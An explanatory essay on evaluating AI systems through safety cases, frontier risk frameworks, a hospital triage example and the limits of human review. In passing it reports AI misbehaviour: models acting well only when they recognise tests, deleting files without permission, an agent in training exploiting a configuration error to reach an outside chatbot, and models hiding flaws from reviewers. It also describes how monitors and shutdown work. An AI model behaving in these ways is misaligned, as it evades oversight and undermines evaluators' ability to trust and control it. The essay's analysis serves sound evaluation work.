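A novice attacker may gain more from a model than an expert, who can do much of the work without it. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May to explain how OpenAI meets new legal requirements, takes account of this in its tiers for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the second of three tiers if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with a novice who has the tools available in 2021. It reaches the third tier if it enables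 an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole process without people once connected to the right equipment.

Evaluators need skilled testers even when the danger comes from novices, because an expert could extract instructions from a model and post them online for novices to follow. Even skilled testers may not find everything a model can do. OpenAI treats the result of a one-time capability test as a "lower-bound", since better prompts and tools may bring out more. It has also treated models as having crossed a danger threshold when it had no direct evidence of this but couldn't rule it out.

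A model may act harmfully without any user wanting the harm, for example by deleting files it had no permission to touch. The risk then depends mainly on conditions such as how long the model works, what it can access and whether anyone seems to be watching. If models behave differently when they recognise a test, the usual statistics can be badly wrong. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 tests without a harmful action suggest a rate below one in 1,000. But if the model recognised 90% of them as tests and behaved well for that reason, the limit rises to one in 100, because only the other 300 are informative, and the evaluators may not know which ones those are.

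OpenAI argues in its July article on long-running models that tests should match the mix and length of tasks in actual use. A two-minute test can't show what a model does after two days of failed attempts. OpenAI also points out that each step can look acceptable on its own while the whole sequence leads to something nobody would approve.

A good result for one of these dangers is weak evidence about the others. Rabanser and colleagues measured how agents cope with natural variation and accidental faults but deliberately left out attacks, so a high score on their metrics doesn't show that an agent would resist a criminal. A better result for one danger can even come with a worse result for another. A model that refuses every question about lethal doses will frustrate a poisoner, but also a nurse who wants to check whether a prescription is too high. A model that knows more chemistry will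 make fewer mistakes in a student's homework but could be more useful to the poisoner.

### How a safety case ties a claim to a use

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the triage assistant at the hospital's front desk, a very short one might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | From March to August, registered nurses who use version 4 with the current instructions will miss at most 1% of emergencies, half as many as with the paper protocol |
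| Evidence | In a trial on ordinary shifts, nurses with the assistant missed 4 of 1,000 emergencies; nurses with the paper protocol missed 20 of 1,000 |
| Assumptions | Each nurse sees at most 12 patients an hour; the panel judged urgency correctly; patients resemble those in the trial |
| Triggers for review | A new model version or new instructions; busier shifts; a new epidemic; four missed emergencies in one month |

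With 4 misses in 1,000 emergencies, the hospital can be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below 1%, if the misses are independent. The comparison with the paper protocol helps explain why 1% is acceptable. A safety case has to defend the requirement as well as the evidence that the system meets it, because a system can reliably meet a dangerous requirement.

If the hospital wants to put the assistant on its website, the case no longer applies, because it covers use by registered nurses, not by patients at home. The hospital can therefore ask for new evidence before the website fails. It could not tell from a test score without a stated use that new evidence was needed.

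Suppose the department sees 300 emergencies a month and the trigger is four or more misses in a month. If nurses continue to miss 0.4% of emergencies, chance alone will set off the trigger in about one month in 30. If the rate rises to 2%, there is an 85% chance of setting it off in the first month. If the rate rises only to the 1% limit, that chance is about a third, so the hospital should also look at the total over several months. These figures assume that the hospital discovers every emergency its nurses miss.

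Pan and colleagues propose a similar document, a "reliability case", whose evidence expires when the model, its tools or the documents it retrieves change. Frequent updates would make this a lot of work if every change meant starting again. Ferrario and Hatherley describe one solution from the US regulator of medical devices, which lets a manufacturer specify in advance which changes it expects to make and how it will check them. They also note that two copies of the same system can behave differently at different sites, for example because of local data or update schedules. One hospital's safety case may therefore not apply to another hospital that bought the same product.

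A well-organized safety case can still rest on a false assumption, and the people who write it usually want the system approved. Someone who has no stake in the approval should therefore try to refute it.

### What developers' documents say about users

OpenAI wants structured safety documents before it continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and feedback. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (OpenAI, September 2026) calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" but acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings complex behaviour. A training run has no customers, so its safety case must mainly address what the model might do by itself.

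OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) distinguishes between research, internal deployment and external deployment. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes the users and safeguards at each stage. During research, OpenAI keeps the model in an isolated environment and monitors it, because the company can't yet rely on training alone to prevent harm. During internal deployment, employees use the model for real work, and it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Before this stage, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around restrictions, partly by replaying records of employees' past coding work.

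The public release adds many users, some of whom will try to make the model cause harm. OpenAI then runs more tests and has outsiders test its most capable models. It also investigates suspicious use across several accounts, which makes opening 100 accounts less useful to an attacker. It offers stronger capabilities only to vetted users, such as cyber defenders and life scientists. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each new stage. OpenAI therefore doesn't treat one judgment about the model as valid for everyone who might use it.

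OpenAI's governance framework requires a written justification for accepting a risk, including foreseeable conditions under which it may no longer hold. These conditions correspond to the assumptions and triggers in a safety case. OpenAI decides at least every six months whether the report on each of its most capable models needs updating.

The governance framework gives the most detail about users who are attackers: novices and experts in biology, and small organisations that want to scale up cyberattacks. Its four risk categories are cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. None of these covers ordinary mistakes, such as telling a patient with a heart attack to rest. This is reasonable in a document about catastrophes, but a hospital shouldn't take a good result under the framework as evidence that a model is suitable for triage.

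Google DeepMind (2025) describes a safety case as an "assessable argument" that the developer has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. A company governance body must approve it before general release, and the company updates it afterwards. In September 2025, the company extended these reviews to large internal rollouts of models above certain capability thresholds, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Google's current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still begins with capability levels at which a model could pose severe risks. Like OpenAI's framework, it is a poor guide to how often ordinary users will get a wrong answer.

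### Who can test what

Usually only the developer can test a model with its safeguards removed, examine its training and compare unreleased versions. It should therefore test for the worst misuse and for harmful actions by the model, and measure errors in the most common uses. It can't test how nurses in a particular hospital behave on a night shift, so the hospital, as operator, has to test the configured system with its own instructions, records and staff.

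Regulators can examine evidence from both developers and operators, and compare incident reports from many operators. If 200 hospitals use the same assistant and each discovers two missed emergencies a year, no single hospital is likely to see a pattern. A regulator with all 400 reports might find that half concern pregnant women. It could then require the developer to investigate and warn the hospitals.

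OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026) proposes a similar division of responsibility for security. Developers, the services that host models, the organisations that deploy them and their users would each have to secure the systems they control. OpenAI also wants public institutions to have the capacity to test models before release. In November, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would independently assess the company's models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring.

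One objection is that dividing the work lets developers shift responsibility to people who know less and have less money. A developer could sell a general-purpose model, say that it is safe only for tested uses, and blame a village clinic for not testing it. The clinic may have two nurses and no statistician. It also can't see the training data or stop the developer from changing the model.

Each party should be responsible for what it can find out and change. If a model can help a novice make a weapon, a clinic using it could neither have discovered this nor fixed it, so the developer is responsible. The developer must also tell operators about known weaknesses and updates. It should remain responsible for common uses even if its terms of service exclude them. If its logs contain a million conversations a week about chest pain, patients are among its users. The clinic remains responsible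 for its own decisions, such as connecting the model to patient records or leaving it unsupervised at night. Small clinics could share one evaluation if their nurses and patients are similar enough.

This reply works only if someone can enforce the division. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI is now rewriting that framework. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an online commentary, criticises Google's framework for relying on internal judgment with "limited external accountability". OpenAI supports mandatory national rules and Californian bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors.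 Until such rules exist, the objection is strong, because developers largely decide for themselves whether they have tested enough.

### Whether human review can make up for an unreliable system

Human review will rarely make an unreliable system good enough for dangerous work, though it can further improve a system that is already reliable. If a system makes errors at rate e and reviewers catch a share c of them, the remaining error rate is e(1 − c). To bring the remaining rate down to 0.1%, reviewers must catch 98% of the errors if the system starts at 5%, but only half if it starts at 0.2%.

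Reviewers can catch more errors if the system's confidence scores show which answers are most likely to be wrong. Suppose a system produces 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong. If reviewers check everything quickly and catch 60% of the errors, 20 remain. Suppose instead that 40 of the errors are among the 100 answers with the lowest confidence scores. If reviewers check only those, they can spend ten times as long on each. If they catch 90% of the errors there, 14 remain in total. But if the scores are no better than chance at identifying errors, those 100 answers will contain only about five, and reviewers who catch all of them will still miss about 45.

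Review also has to happen before the harm does. A lawyer can take time to correct a draft contract, but someone who reviews an agent's payments the next morning may find the money gone. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training at OpenAI exploited a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, a monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. An agent that acted every five seconds could take 1,800 actions in that time. OpenAI now stops such jobs automatically when it detects internet access, and can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

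A reviewer who approves one step at a time may miss where the steps are leading. After problems with a long-running model, OpenAI added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work so the user can inspect it. Using AI to check AI has the same weakness as adding a second sensor in targeting, because the second may miss the same errors as the first. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together.

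People can also make a system's results worse, as the Penda clinicians did by often disregarding good advice. Review works best when the reviewer has information the system lacks, has time to use it, and can stop or reverse the action. For example, a nurse who can see a patient turning grey meets all three conditions.

Review by the user does not protect against misuse, because the user wants the harm, so someone else has to do the review, such as the company's own investigators. Review is also less dependable if the model is trying to hide something. The second of OpenAI's three tiers for loss of control includes models that can insert software flaws that "survive expert review". Evaluators have to plant such flaws and count how many reviewers find to learn whether they would be caught, since a reviewer who catches nearly every accidental mistake may still miss a flaw that a model has carefully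 hidden.
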